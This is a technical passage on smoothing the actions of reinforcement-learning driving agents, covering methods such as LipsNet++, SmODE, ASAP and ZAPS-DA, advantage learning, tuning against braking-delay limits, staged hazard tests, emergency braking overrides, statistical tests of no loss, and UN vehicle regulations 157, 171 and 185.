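A penalty acts only on the states that come up in training, but the design of the network can limit its sensitivity everywhere. The most common way to do this is *spectral normalisation*, which rescales each layer so that it can't enlarge a difference between two inputs. Barbara and colleagues found it too restrictive in Pong, where no network with spectral normalisation and a Lipschitz bound of 20 or less learned to win. Networks with more flexible Sandwich layers still played well and resisted noise at a bound of 10. They performed worse at a bound of 5, though they may have needed longer training.

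LipsNet, from 2023, lets the limit vary from state to state. It controls the size of the network's Jacobian, which measures how fast each output changes with each input. In *LipsNet++*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute fluctuating commands to noisy observations and to a policy whose output changes too sharply with its input, and they give the network a separate layer to address each cause. The first layer learns which frequencies in the observations to keep and which to suppress as noise. The second keeps the Jacobian small. They report better noise robustness and smoother actions than earlier methods, but in the hardest overtaking test of Liang and colleagues' DWS study, LipsNet++ succeeded in only a fifth of runs.

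Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ODE-based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, build the filter into the neurons. In their network, SmODE, the internal state $x$ of a neuron follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f\cdot(g - x)$$

where $g$ is the value the neuron moves towards and $f$ is how fast it moves. A small $f$ filters out noise but delays the response, so the network learns to vary $f$ with the situation. When a simulated vehicle followed a path with noisy measurements, its commands changed 81.7% less from step to step than those of an ordinary network. Unlike a penalty, this design also gives the policy a memory, because each neuron starts from its state at the previous step.

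### Comparing an action with its prediction

CAPS and L2C2 both invent nearby states, some of which may never occur on a real road. ASAP, the method that Kwak and Hwang published in January 2026, uses only recorded ones. It treats two states as similar if both could have followed the same previous state. The network has an extra output, $\pi_P$, that learns to predict the next command from the preceding state, and the policy pays for departing from the prediction:

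$$L_S = \|\pi(s_t)-\pi_P(s_{t-1})\|^2$$

Because a predictor can learn a regular alternation between left and right as easily as steady driving, this term alone wouldn't reliably prevent oscillation. ASAP adds a second term from *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a method known as Grad-CAPS:

$$L_T = \left\|\frac{\Delta_{t+1}-\Delta_t}{\tanh(\Delta_{t+1}+\Delta_t)+\varepsilon}\right\|^2$$

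where $\Delta_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$ is the latest change in the command and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If the steering command rises steadily from 0 to 0.1 to 0.2, the numerator is zero and there is no penalty. If it goes from 0 to 0.1 and back to 0, the denominator is almost zero and the penalty is very large. The term therefore singles out reversals, whereas CAPS penalises every change.

Kwak and Hwang compared the methods on six simulated control tasks. The table gives the results for a hopping robot and a walking robot, both trained with PPO. Lower scores mean smoother commands.

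| Method | Hopper, return | Hopper, score | Walker, return | Walker, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no smoothing | 2,902 | 1.709 | 2,654 | 1.764 |
| CAPS | 2,362 | 0.281 | 2,179 | 0.565 |
| L2C2 | 2,345 | 1.344 | 2,014 | 1.686 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,737 | 0.193 | 1,967 | 0.342 |
| ASAP | 2,691 | 0.179 | 3,128 | 0.345 |

Across the six tasks, ASAP lowered the score by an average of 43% with PPO and 28% with SAC. The returns have standard deviations of around 1,000, so most of the differences between them could be due to chance. In a separate test on the hopping robot, the second term alone reduced the score from 1.709 to 0.241, and adding the prediction term lowered it to 0.179. Kwak and Hwang suspect that ASAP's return was lower there because it smoothed too much where the robot has to react quickly.

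They also added ASAP to LipsNet, this time with SAC. On the hopping robot, LipsNet alone scored 0.838, hardly better than plain SAC's 0.856, but adding ASAP lowered the score to 0.381. A bounded network and a penalty can therefore complement each other.

### A second actor trained on filtered actions

Of these methods, ZAPS-DA is the closest to driving, since Shamass (2026) developed it for driving simulators. A heavy car smooths out rapid changes in its commands, so jittery and steady commands of the same average strength move it in almost the same way. The critic therefore assigns both nearly the same value, and training does not favor the steady ones.

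Filtering the commands on the road is an obvious remedy, but Shamass calculates that an ordinary moving average would delay them by about 0.84 seconds to achieve the same smoothness as his method. At 25 m/s, that is 21 metres. A filter without this delay has to look at future commands as well as past ones, which is possible only with recorded data. Training therefore works as follows:

1. An ordinary SAC agent learns to drive, with no smoothness penalty.
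2. For each recorded moment, the program fits a curve to the commands just before and after it and stores the curve's value at that moment. With ten decisions a second, the window covers 17 steering commands but only 7 throttle commands.
3. A second actor learns to produce the stored value from the current state alone.
4. The second actor drives the car, without any filter.

In the MetaDrive simulator, this reduced steering jitter by a factor of 14 to 21, depending on the measure, and lowered the reward by 6.3%. Shamass then compared it with CAPS, using three training runs per method and 150 drives per run.

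| Method | Reward | Reached the goal | Crashed | Reduction in steering jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 252 | 83% | 9% | – |
| CAPS, learned temperature | 292 | 93% | 7% | 2.0 times |
| CAPS, fixed temperature | 282 | 86% | 12% | 3.2 times |
| ZAPS-DA | 251 | 80% | 14% | 14.7 times |

ZAPS-DA was by far the smoothest but had the most crashes, with a higher crash rate than SAC in all three runs. The difference is significant when the drives are pooled (p = 0.013) but not when each run counts as one result (p = 0.137). Shamass treats it as real. In a second simulator, where the car follows another vehicle, failures fell from 2.0% to 0.7%, a drop from only three drives to one.

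CAPS was difficult to tune. Training SAC with a learned temperature failed at the published penalty weight. The penalty made the policy less random, so SAC kept raising the temperature to compensate until the numbers overflowed. Anyone who adds a smoothness penalty to SAC should therefore log the temperature during training.

### Why smooth values can still flip the action

None of these experiments measured how often a driving agent switches between discrete actions, but the penalties are easy to adapt. An engineer can penalise differences in action probabilities, as Shen and colleagues do, or in Q-values, instead of differences between commands.

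The difficulty comes afterwards, when the agent picks the action with the highest value. That choice is a step function: it stays the same while the values change and then jumps. Suppose the car is $d$ metres behind a lorry, and

$$Q(\text{FASTER}) = 25 + 0.002\,(d-40), \qquad Q(\text{IDLE}) = 25 - 0.002\,(d-40)$$

| Distance | FASTER | IDLE | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 m | 25.0040 | 24.9960 | FASTER |
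| 40.1 m | 25.0002 | 24.9998 | FASTER |
| 39.9 m | 24.9998 | 25.0002 | IDLE |
| 38 m | 24.9960 | 25.0040 | IDLE |

Both values are smooth, changing by only 0.002 per metre. But they cross at 40 metres, where an error of 20 centimetres in the measured distance is enough to flip the action. Making the slopes ten times gentler doesn't help, because the values still cross at 40 metres. The Lipschitz formula for the largest harmless error, $g/(\sqrt2 L)$, gives the same result, because smoothing divides both $L$ and the action gap $g$ by ten.

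Smoothing helps when the errors in the network's estimates vary from one state to the next. These errors can make the estimated values of the two actions cross several times between 45 and 35 metres, and an agent closing in on the lorry then switches actions at every crossing. If smoothing leaves a single crossing, the agent switches once.

Smoothing the policy can make an agent that samples its actions switch more often. If the probability of FASTER drops from 1 to 0 between two decisions and IDLE takes over, the agent switches exactly once. If a penalty on changes between consecutive states spreads the drop evenly over ten decisions, the sum of squared changes in the two probabilities falls from 2 to 0.2, but the expected number of switches rises from 1 to 3.4, because both actions remain likely for several decisions. In the extreme case, a policy that picks each of five actions with a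 probability of 20% in every state incurs zero smoothness penalty, yet it switches at 80% of its decisions.

Policy smoothness therefore doesn't guarantee *action-sequence smoothness*, meaning that the car rarely changes its action unnecessarily. A greedy policy that depends only on the current traffic picks the same action in the same traffic, whatever it did before. To keep its previous action near a point where the values of two actions cross, the agent needs some form of memory, such as a hysteresis margin, or the previous action as an input combined with a switching cost.

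Such a margin can be smaller if the network is smoother. If the measured distance fluctuates by 10 centimetres around 40 metres, the difference between the two Q-values varies by at most 0.0004 either way, and a margin of 0.001 prevents all the switching. With slopes ten times as steep, the difference varies by up to 0.004 and the margin has to be about 0.005. For exact Q-values and a discount factor of 0.99, this larger margin raises the earlier bound on the lost return from 0.1 to 0.5.

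ZAPS-DA is harder to adapt to discrete actions, because a filter can't average LANE_LEFT and LANE_RIGHT. The second actor could instead learn the most common action within a window of recorded decisions. In the Highway simulator, this would remove most ordinary lane changes, since the agent picks LANE_LEFT for one second and IDLE before and after. The filter would have to work on the target lane and target speed. Even then, the second actor would choose from the current state alone and could still flip between actions at a crossing.

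### Widening the action gap

Smoothing reduces the network's sensitivity but doesn't remove near-ties between action values. Other methods widen the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions during training. They do this by modifying the *Bellman operator* $\mathcal{T}$, the rule that replaces each estimate $Q(s,a)$ with DQN's usual target, averaged over the possible next states.

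*Advantage learning*, in the version that Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues give in *Increasing the Action Gap*, subtracts a share $\alpha$ of the action's current shortfall:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{AL}}Q(s,a) = \mathcal{T}Q(s,a) - \alpha\big[V(s)-Q(s,a)\big], \qquad V(s)=\max_{b}Q(s,b)$$

The best action has no shortfall and keeps its value. Every other action loses value until the subtraction balances. If $G$ is the true gap and $\tilde G$ the widened one, then $\tilde G = G + \alpha\tilde G$, so

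$$\tilde G = \frac{G}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, a gap of 0.02 becomes 0.2. If the network's error in the difference between two values is 0.002, then in the lorry example it could originally rank the actions wrongly anywhere within 50 centimetres of the crossing. With the wider gap, it could do so only within 5 centimetres, provided its errors don't grow as well.

The crossing stays at 40 metres because every gap grows by the same factor. An agent with exact values would switch as often as before, and so would one whose switching comes from errors in the measured distance. Advantage learning therefore reduces switching only when the network's estimation errors cause it. Any hysteresis margin also needs rescaling, because with $\alpha = 0.9$, a margin of 0.01 on the widened values corresponds to a true difference of 0.001.

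*Persistent advantage learning* is meant for agents that decide many times a second, where switching rarely may be an advantage. It takes the larger of two values:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{PAL}}Q(s,a) = \max\Big\{\mathcal{T}_{\text{AL}}Q(s,a),\; r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a)\big]\Big\}$$

The second value assumes that the agent repeats action $a$ at the next step. Suppose FASTER is worth 25.00 and IDLE 24.98. With $\alpha = 0.9$, one update of advantage learning lowers IDLE to 24.962. If IDLE will be the best action one step later, the second value is 24.98, so IDLE keeps that value and avoids the subtraction. If IDLE will again be worth 0.02 less than the best action, the second value is only about 24.960, so the update still lowers IDLE to 24.962.

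The preference for persistence is weaker than the name suggests, because the formula doesn't contain the agent's previous action. Bellemare and colleagues prove that both operators eventually lead to an optimal policy when the values are exact. If that policy switches actions often, an agent trained with either operator will also switch often.

The experiments measured game scores but not how often the agent switched actions. Advantage learning scored significantly better than DQN on 37 of 60 Atari games and worse on one, and the persistent version scored better on 35 and worse on one. The persistent version beat the plain one on 16 games and lost to it on 6. In a recorded game of Space Invaders, both gave much larger action gaps than DQN. The operators are worth trying on a driving agent because of these results and because each changes only one line of DQN's learning rule, but an engineer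 would have to count the switches to find out whether they help.

Wider gaps can slow learning. If the network wrongly ranks the best action second, advantage learning lowers that action's value and entrenches the mistake. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (Zhang, Gan and Tan, 2022) demonstrates this on a row of 11 squares. The squares on the right give a reward of 1 per step, and the far left square gives 3, but the agent has to cross squares with a reward of −1 to reach it. The ordinary operator found the best policy after 78 rounds of updates, while advantage learning took 138. Overtaking a lorry can have a similar structure if the agent first has to give up the reward for keeping right.

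Their remedy is to widen a gap only if it is small. The subtraction applies when

$$\frac{Q(s,a)-Q_l}{V(s)-Q_l}\geq c$$

where $Q_l$ is a lower limit on the Q-values and $c$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With $V(s)=25$, $Q_l=0$ and $c=0.9$, it would affect only actions worth at least 22.5. This version took 113 rounds, and its average gap was 15.7, compared with 1.65 for the ordinary operator and 163 for plain advantage learning. It suits action oscillation well, because needless switches occur mostly between actions of nearly equal value.

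### Sharp reactions that smoothing removes

Some tasks need a policy that changes abruptly. To swing a pendulum upright, for example, the motor has to reverse its push at certain points. Barbara and colleagues found that performance on this task suffered when they tightened the Lipschitz bound from 4 to 3. They suggest that a network with such a tight bound may be unable to represent any good policy.

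For a car, the most important abrupt change is braking. Shamass widened ZAPS-DA's throttle window from 7 commands to 17, the same as for steering. In a test of 100 drives, the original actor reached its goal in 84% and crashed in 13%, while the smoothed actor reached its goal in 55% and crashed in 39%. The longer window had averaged out the short, hard braking that keeps the car from hitting the vehicle ahead. Widening the steering window from 17 to 21 commands was less harmful, but it doubled the loss of reward to 12.5% and didn't make the steering any smoother.

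Q-values have the same problem where a slightly shorter gap would lead to a collision. Suppose FASTER is worth 25 when the gap ahead is just large enough and 0 when it is one metre shorter. If the network's values can change by at most 5 per metre, it must spread that drop over at least five metres. It will therefore underestimate FASTER at some safe gaps, which makes the car overcautious, or overestimate it at some unsafe ones, which is dangerous.

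An engineer can reduce this risk by excluding from the penalty any pair of states in which one action is close to causing a collision. In a simulator, the time to collision can identify these pairs. Smoothing the lane choice more than the choice between FASTER, IDLE and SLOWER follows the same logic as ZAPS-DA's shorter throttle window, but a car that must swerve around an obstacle must also be able to change its lane choice immediately.

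## Deciding whether a smoother policy is good enough to drive

Every smoothing method has a setting that makes the agent switch actions less often, such as the size of a switching cost, a hysteresis margin or a minimum inertia weight. An engineer can raise it until the switching almost stops. It is hard to know how far to raise it, because the average return can stay nearly constant well past the point where the car becomes too slow to react.

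### Choosing the strength of smoothing

1. Write down the limits on collisions and reaction time, and the scenes that will test them. Anyone who sees the results first will be tempted to set the limits where a favourite policy passes.
2. Record an unsmoothed baseline, including its return, oscillation, collisions and braking delay. Test it greedily too.
3. Train at four or five smoothing strengths, with several random seeds for each and the same traffic and decision interval throughout.
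4. Plot return against oscillation, with one point for each setting. Use the original reward, without any switching penalty.
5. Discard every setting that another beats on both.
6. Test the remaining settings against the limits, and take the smoothest one that passes.
7. Test the chosen network again in scenes that played no part in the choice. The winner among several settings usually owes something to luck.

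This example uses invented numbers. An agent drives on a motorway, chooses an action five times a second and can earn a return of up to 40 per drive. The braking delay is the longest one measured in a set of cut-in tests, and the engineer set its limit at 0.6 seconds in advance.

| Switching cost | Return | Oscillation ratio | Result of step 5 | Braking delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 34.0 | 0.30 | Discarded, 0.01 is better on both | 0.3 s |
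| 0.01 | 34.3 | 0.18 | Kept | 0.3 s |
| 0.02 | 34.2 | 0.11 | Kept | 0.5 s |
| 0.05 | 33.6 | 0.13 | Discarded, 0.02 is better on both | Not tested |
| 0.10 | 34.1 | 0.04 | Kept | 1.1 s |

A penalty of 0.10 looks like the obvious choice if we consider only return and oscillation. It removes most of the switching, and the policy's return is only 0.6% below the best.

In the cut-in test, the agent is travelling at 30 m/s when another car moves into its lane 16 metres ahead at 20 m/s. If the agent brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by 8.3 metres before the speeds match. Each 0.1 seconds of delay before braking shrinks it by another metre, so the agent must start braking within 0.77 seconds to avoid a collision. With a penalty of 0.02, it brakes after 0.5 seconds and keeps a gap of 2.7 metres. With a penalty of 0.10, it brakes after 1.1 seconds and hits the other car at a relative speed of 6.3 m/s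 (23 km/h), so 0.02 is the better choice.

This crash barely changes the average return. If such a cut-in happens in one drive in 2,000 and the crash lowers that drive's return by 20 points, the average falls by 0.01.

The plot in step 5 doesn't include reaction time, so a discarded setting may brake sooner than the one that beat it. If every remaining setting fails the safety limits, the engineer should test the discarded ones before training more. A setting that loses by less than the usual variation between seeds is also worth keeping.

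### Tests that average return misses

Ordinary test drives contain few emergencies, so the engineer has to stage them. The agent should face each hazard at several moments within the decision interval and after different previous actions, especially after FASTER. The agent's longest delay in responding to a hazard matters more than its average delay.

UN rules provide a useful starting point for **cut-ins**. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN commission that sets vehicle standards for many countries, covers systems that drive a car on motorways without continuous input from a driver. Such a system has to avoid a slower car that cuts in at a steady speed if the time to collision is greater than

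$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. The time counts from the moment the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The first term covers braking at 6 m/s², which leaves 0.35 seconds for everything that happens before the brakes act. At a speed difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The car in the invented example would therefore have failed.

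The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment. In the hardest case, the system has 1.07 seconds from the first visible movement until it must be braking fully. An agent that decides once a second can wait almost that long for its next decision, and if a smoothing rule then makes it repeat its last action even once, it will brake too late.

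For a **braking leader**, Regulation 157 requires the system to avoid a collision even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in too close. At 60 km/h the minimum gap is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the agent's car can manage only 6 m/s², the agent has about 1.25 seconds to start braking. In a 2024 paper on simulating the regulation, Alms and colleagues list a third critical scene besides the cut-in and the braking leader. This is the cut-out, in which the car ahead changes lane and exposes another vehicle that it had been blocking from view.

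The pedestrian test needs a different simulator if the agent's state lists only vehicles. The regulation requires the car to avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h, for car speeds up to 60 km/h. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a pedestrian at 5 km/h reaches the middle 1.26 seconds after stepping over the edge. A car at 60 km/h covers 21 metres in that time and needs 19.8 metres to stop at 7 m/s². If the agent waits until the pedestrian is in the lane, it has only 0.07 seconds to begin braking. It therefore has to start slowing earlier, while the hazard is still uncertain, which is when a hysteresis margin is most likely to delay braking.

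Each of these scenes needs a similar but harmless version, such as one where a vehicle in the next lane drifts towards the line and then straightens up. Otherwise, a policy that brakes whenever another vehicle moves would pass.

The engineer should then repeat the scenes under three changes of conditions:

- **Sensor noise.** Add realistic errors to the measured positions and speeds, and record both the braking delay and the number of false alarms. A margin wide enough to ignore the noise may also ignore the first half-second of a real cut-in.
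- **Denser traffic.** More vehicles create more near-ties between actions and also more hazards, so a setting tuned on an open road can fail in either direction. Count missed exits and abandoned overtaking as well as collisions.
- **A different decision interval.** Run the policy at half and at twice the interval used in training. A smoothing rule that counts decisions changes its meaning in seconds. A delay of four decisions lasts 0.8 seconds at five decisions per second but four seconds at one.

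### An emergency override that bypasses smoothing

Even a policy that passes these tests will sometimes meet a hazard that the tests didn't include. A separate override can then brake without waiting for the policy. It has to act directly on the brakes, after every smoothing rule. Otherwise, the Policy Inertia Controller or a hysteresis rule may replace its SLOWER command with the previous action, and a jerk limit may weaken the braking. The override should also rely on measured distance and speed instead of the network's Q-values, because those values may have put the car in danger.

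One suitable trigger is the deceleration the car needs to avoid a collision,

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}^2}{2d}$$

where $d$ is the gap to a vehicle ahead that holds its speed. Regulation 157 treats a collision risk as imminent when braking below 5 m/s² can't prevent the crash, so 5 m/s² is a reasonable threshold.

A single threshold makes the override itself oscillate. If the gap is 10 metres and the car is closing at 10 m/s, $a_{\text{req}}$ is 5 m/s² and the override brakes at 7 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the closing speed is 9.3 m/s, the gap is 9.04 metres and $a_{\text{req}}$ has fallen to 4.8 m/s², so the override releases the brakes. If the policy holds the car's speed for another tenth of a second, the gap shrinks to 8.1 metres, $a_{\text{req}}$ rises to 5.3 m/s² and the brakes come on again. Passengers feel a series of hard jolts, and the car wastes braking distance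 it may need if the vehicle ahead also slows down.

The remedy is to apply hysteresis only to the release of the override. The override should start at once but release the brakes only when the danger has clearly passed, for example when the car has stopped closing on the vehicle ahead. The regulation similarly allows an emergency manoeuvre to end only when the imminent risk has disappeared or the driver has switched the system off. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver-supervised assistance systems, forbids them to suppress the car's automatic emergency braking. It also requires manufacturers to prevent rapid fluctuation between a system's active and stand-by modes.

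After the emergency override releases the brakes, the agent's record of its previous action must contain SLOWER. If it still contains FASTER, the policy's last choice before the emergency, a smoothing rule may accelerate the car back towards the hazard.

False alarms remain a problem, and Uber delayed its emergency braking by a second because of them. Waiting for two consecutive sensor readings 0.05 seconds apart filters out many brief errors and adds far less delay. The engineer should also report how often the override acts in ordinary drives, because a policy that triggers it every few kilometres isn't ready, even if it never crashes.

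### What "no loss of performance" requires

A small experiment will usually find no statistically significant difference between the average returns of two methods even when a real difference exists. Such a result therefore doesn't show that smoothing leaves return unharmed, although researchers often conclude that it does. To support a claim of no loss, the engineer has to choose the largest acceptable loss, called a *margin*, and show that the true loss is smaller. An *equivalence test* sets a margin in both directions. A *non-inferiority test* sets only the lower one, which is enough for return because a higher return is acceptable.

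Take the invented example again, and suppose that each setting has five seeds whose returns have a standard deviation of 0.5. The policy with a switching cost of 0.02 averages 0.2 more than the baseline. The 90% confidence interval for the difference, which corresponds to a 5% risk of error on each side, is

$$0.2 \pm 1.86 \times 0.5\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}} = 0.2 \pm 0.59$$

The confidence interval for the smoothed policy's gain in return runs from −0.39 to +0.79. The policy scored higher over five seeds, but it fails the test with a margin of 1% of the return, or 0.34, because the interval includes larger losses. If the two methods are really equal, the engineer needs about 27 seeds per method for an 80% chance of passing.

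Five seeds are enough to show a large and consistent effect. If smoothing had no effect, the chance that all five smoothed policies would switch actions less often than all five unsmoothed ones would be 1 in 252. But five seeds are too few to reliably detect occasional training failures. If one run in five produces a dangerous policy, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the five runs will produce one.

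Repeating training with more seeds shows how reliable the method is. But a car runs one trained network, so that network needs its own test drives to show how good it is, however well the method did on average.

If a crash loses 20 points, a margin of 0.34 on return would allow 1.7 extra crashes per 100 drives. Collisions therefore need a limit of their own, and checking it takes a great many drives. If the true collision rate is $p$ per drive, the probability of seeing no collision in $n$ drives is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

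$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A hundred drives without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 drives without a collision, or about 4,700 if one of them ends in a collision. To have an 80% chance of detecting that smoothing has doubled the rate from 1 to 2 per 1,000, an engineer needs roughly 23,500 drives with each policy, smoothed and unsmoothed.

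For a car on real roads, the required test distance is impractical. Showing that the car has at most one serious collision per 10 million kilometres takes 30 million kilometres without a serious collision. A single car driving day and night at 90 km/h would need 38 years to cover that distance.

Staging hazards reduces the number of test drives needed. Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one drive in 2,000, and the car passes 300 different cut-in tests without a crash. We can then be 95% confident that it crashes in fewer than 1% of such cut-ins, which means they cause less than one crash per 200,000 drives. Showing the same through ordinary driving would take about 600,000 drives without such a crash. The tests must differ, since running one deterministic scene 300 times counts as a single test. The result also depends on how accurately the frequency of cut-ins is estimated and how closely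 the tests resemble real ones, and it doesn't cover other kinds of crash.

Near misses are more common than crashes, so they give an earlier warning. The regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs summarises an October 2026 document in which the European Commission describes tests of two near-miss measures on SHRP2, a large collection of recorded human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead identified the crash 88% of the time, and the time to collision 83%. That is useful for monitoring, but the results may not carry over from human drivers to a learned policy. A policy that drives smoothly but reacts late might have few near misses for each crash, so the engineer should check in simulation how the policy's near misses relate to its crashes before relying on these measures.

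### What the rules demand

UN rules set requirements for how the car moves, and a low action oscillation ratio is not evidence that the car meets them. Regulation 79, on steering equipment, includes rules for lane changes that the driver starts with the indicator. Regulation 171 allows driver assistance systems to go beyond some of Regulation 79's limits, and Regulation 157 applies when the system drives by itself on a motorway, at up to 130 km/h. The table gives the clauses most relevant to action oscillation from the version of Regulation 157 that took effect in January 2023 and the original version of Regulation 171, from September 2024.

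| Subject | Regulation 157 | Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | A lane change must be predictable and manageable for other road users | The same, for every manoeuvre |
| Continuity | The sideways movement should be one continuous movement, without undue delay | The same, for every manoeuvre |
| Reason | The system may start a lane change only for a reason, such as overtaking a slower vehicle | The system may propose a manoeuvre only for a justifiable reason, and may not start it once the reason has gone |
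| Steadiness | The car should move stably in its lane, to avoid confusing others | The system must help to keep the car in a stable position in its lane |
| Braking | After a cut-in, the car must restore its gap without harsh braking, except in an emergency | Braking must stay manageable for the driver and other traffic, unless safety requires more |
| Sideways acceleration in a lane change, beyond that from the bend | Should not exceed 1 m/s² | Should not exceed 1.5 m/s² |

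In the table, "should" mostly stands for "shall aim to". Under Regulation 171, systems should generally meet such a requirement, although circumstances may sometimes make this inappropriate or impossible. A single abandoned lane change is not automatically a violation. Regulation 157 explicitly allows the car to abandon a lane change if the situation requires it, and to steer back if traffic permits. An agent that alternates between LANE_LEFT and LANE_RIGHT on an open road has no such justification. To tell the two cases apart afterwards, the manufacturer needs a log of the traffic at each reversal.

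Some clauses directly affect the choice of smoothing method. Regulation 171 normally requires the car to signal for at least three seconds before it starts to cross the line, so an agent that switches decisions every second would signal manoeuvres it never makes. The regulation also limits sideways jerk to 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second. Under Regulation 157, if a lane change leaves too little room for the car behind, the system may not brake harder for two seconds afterwards, except for reasons such as an imminent collision. A policy that picks LANE_LEFT and then SLOWER could easily break this rule.

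None of the clauses in the table bans needless braking outright. The closest are the requirement for stable motion and a general duty in Regulation 157 to anticipate other road users' actions and change speed gently. The Council of the EU lists changes to all three regulations among the proposals for a UN vote in June 2026, so anyone seeking approval should check the latest amendments.

The broader rules for automated driving are newer. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved them that same month. There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. The first, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The second is a global technical regulation for countries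 such as the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country then decides how much of it to put into national law.

The draft global regulation on automated driving systems (ADS) sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley. It contains general duties, such as that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must instead present a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system can drive safely, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. It must also monitor the cars after they go on sale. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which already governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, similarly requires the manufacturer to show that the system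 is free of unreasonable safety risks. A record of how the team selected the policy, including the limits it set in advance, would be useful evidence in such a case.

The new regulation's clause on unreasonable disruption of traffic is the one most relevant to needless braking. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal from April on how to interpret it. The proposal counts it as normal interaction when other drivers have to adapt to an automated car joining a motorway, slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn. Repeated braking on an open road is unlike these examples, so an authority could plausibly treat it as a disruption, but the summary doesn't mention such a case.

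Regulators are still working out how to assess a driving system that consists of a single neural network. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN working group that such systems make it hard to see why the car acted as it did, reproduce the behaviour and find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the problems first and considering amendments later. A smaller discrete-action agent raises some of the same concerns, but records of its decisions are easier to examine because it chooses from a short list of actions. If the manufacturer stores the network's weights, each state, the Q-values and any random numbers used for sampling, an investigator can replay a decision exactly and see whether the policy, the smoothing rule or the override chose the action.
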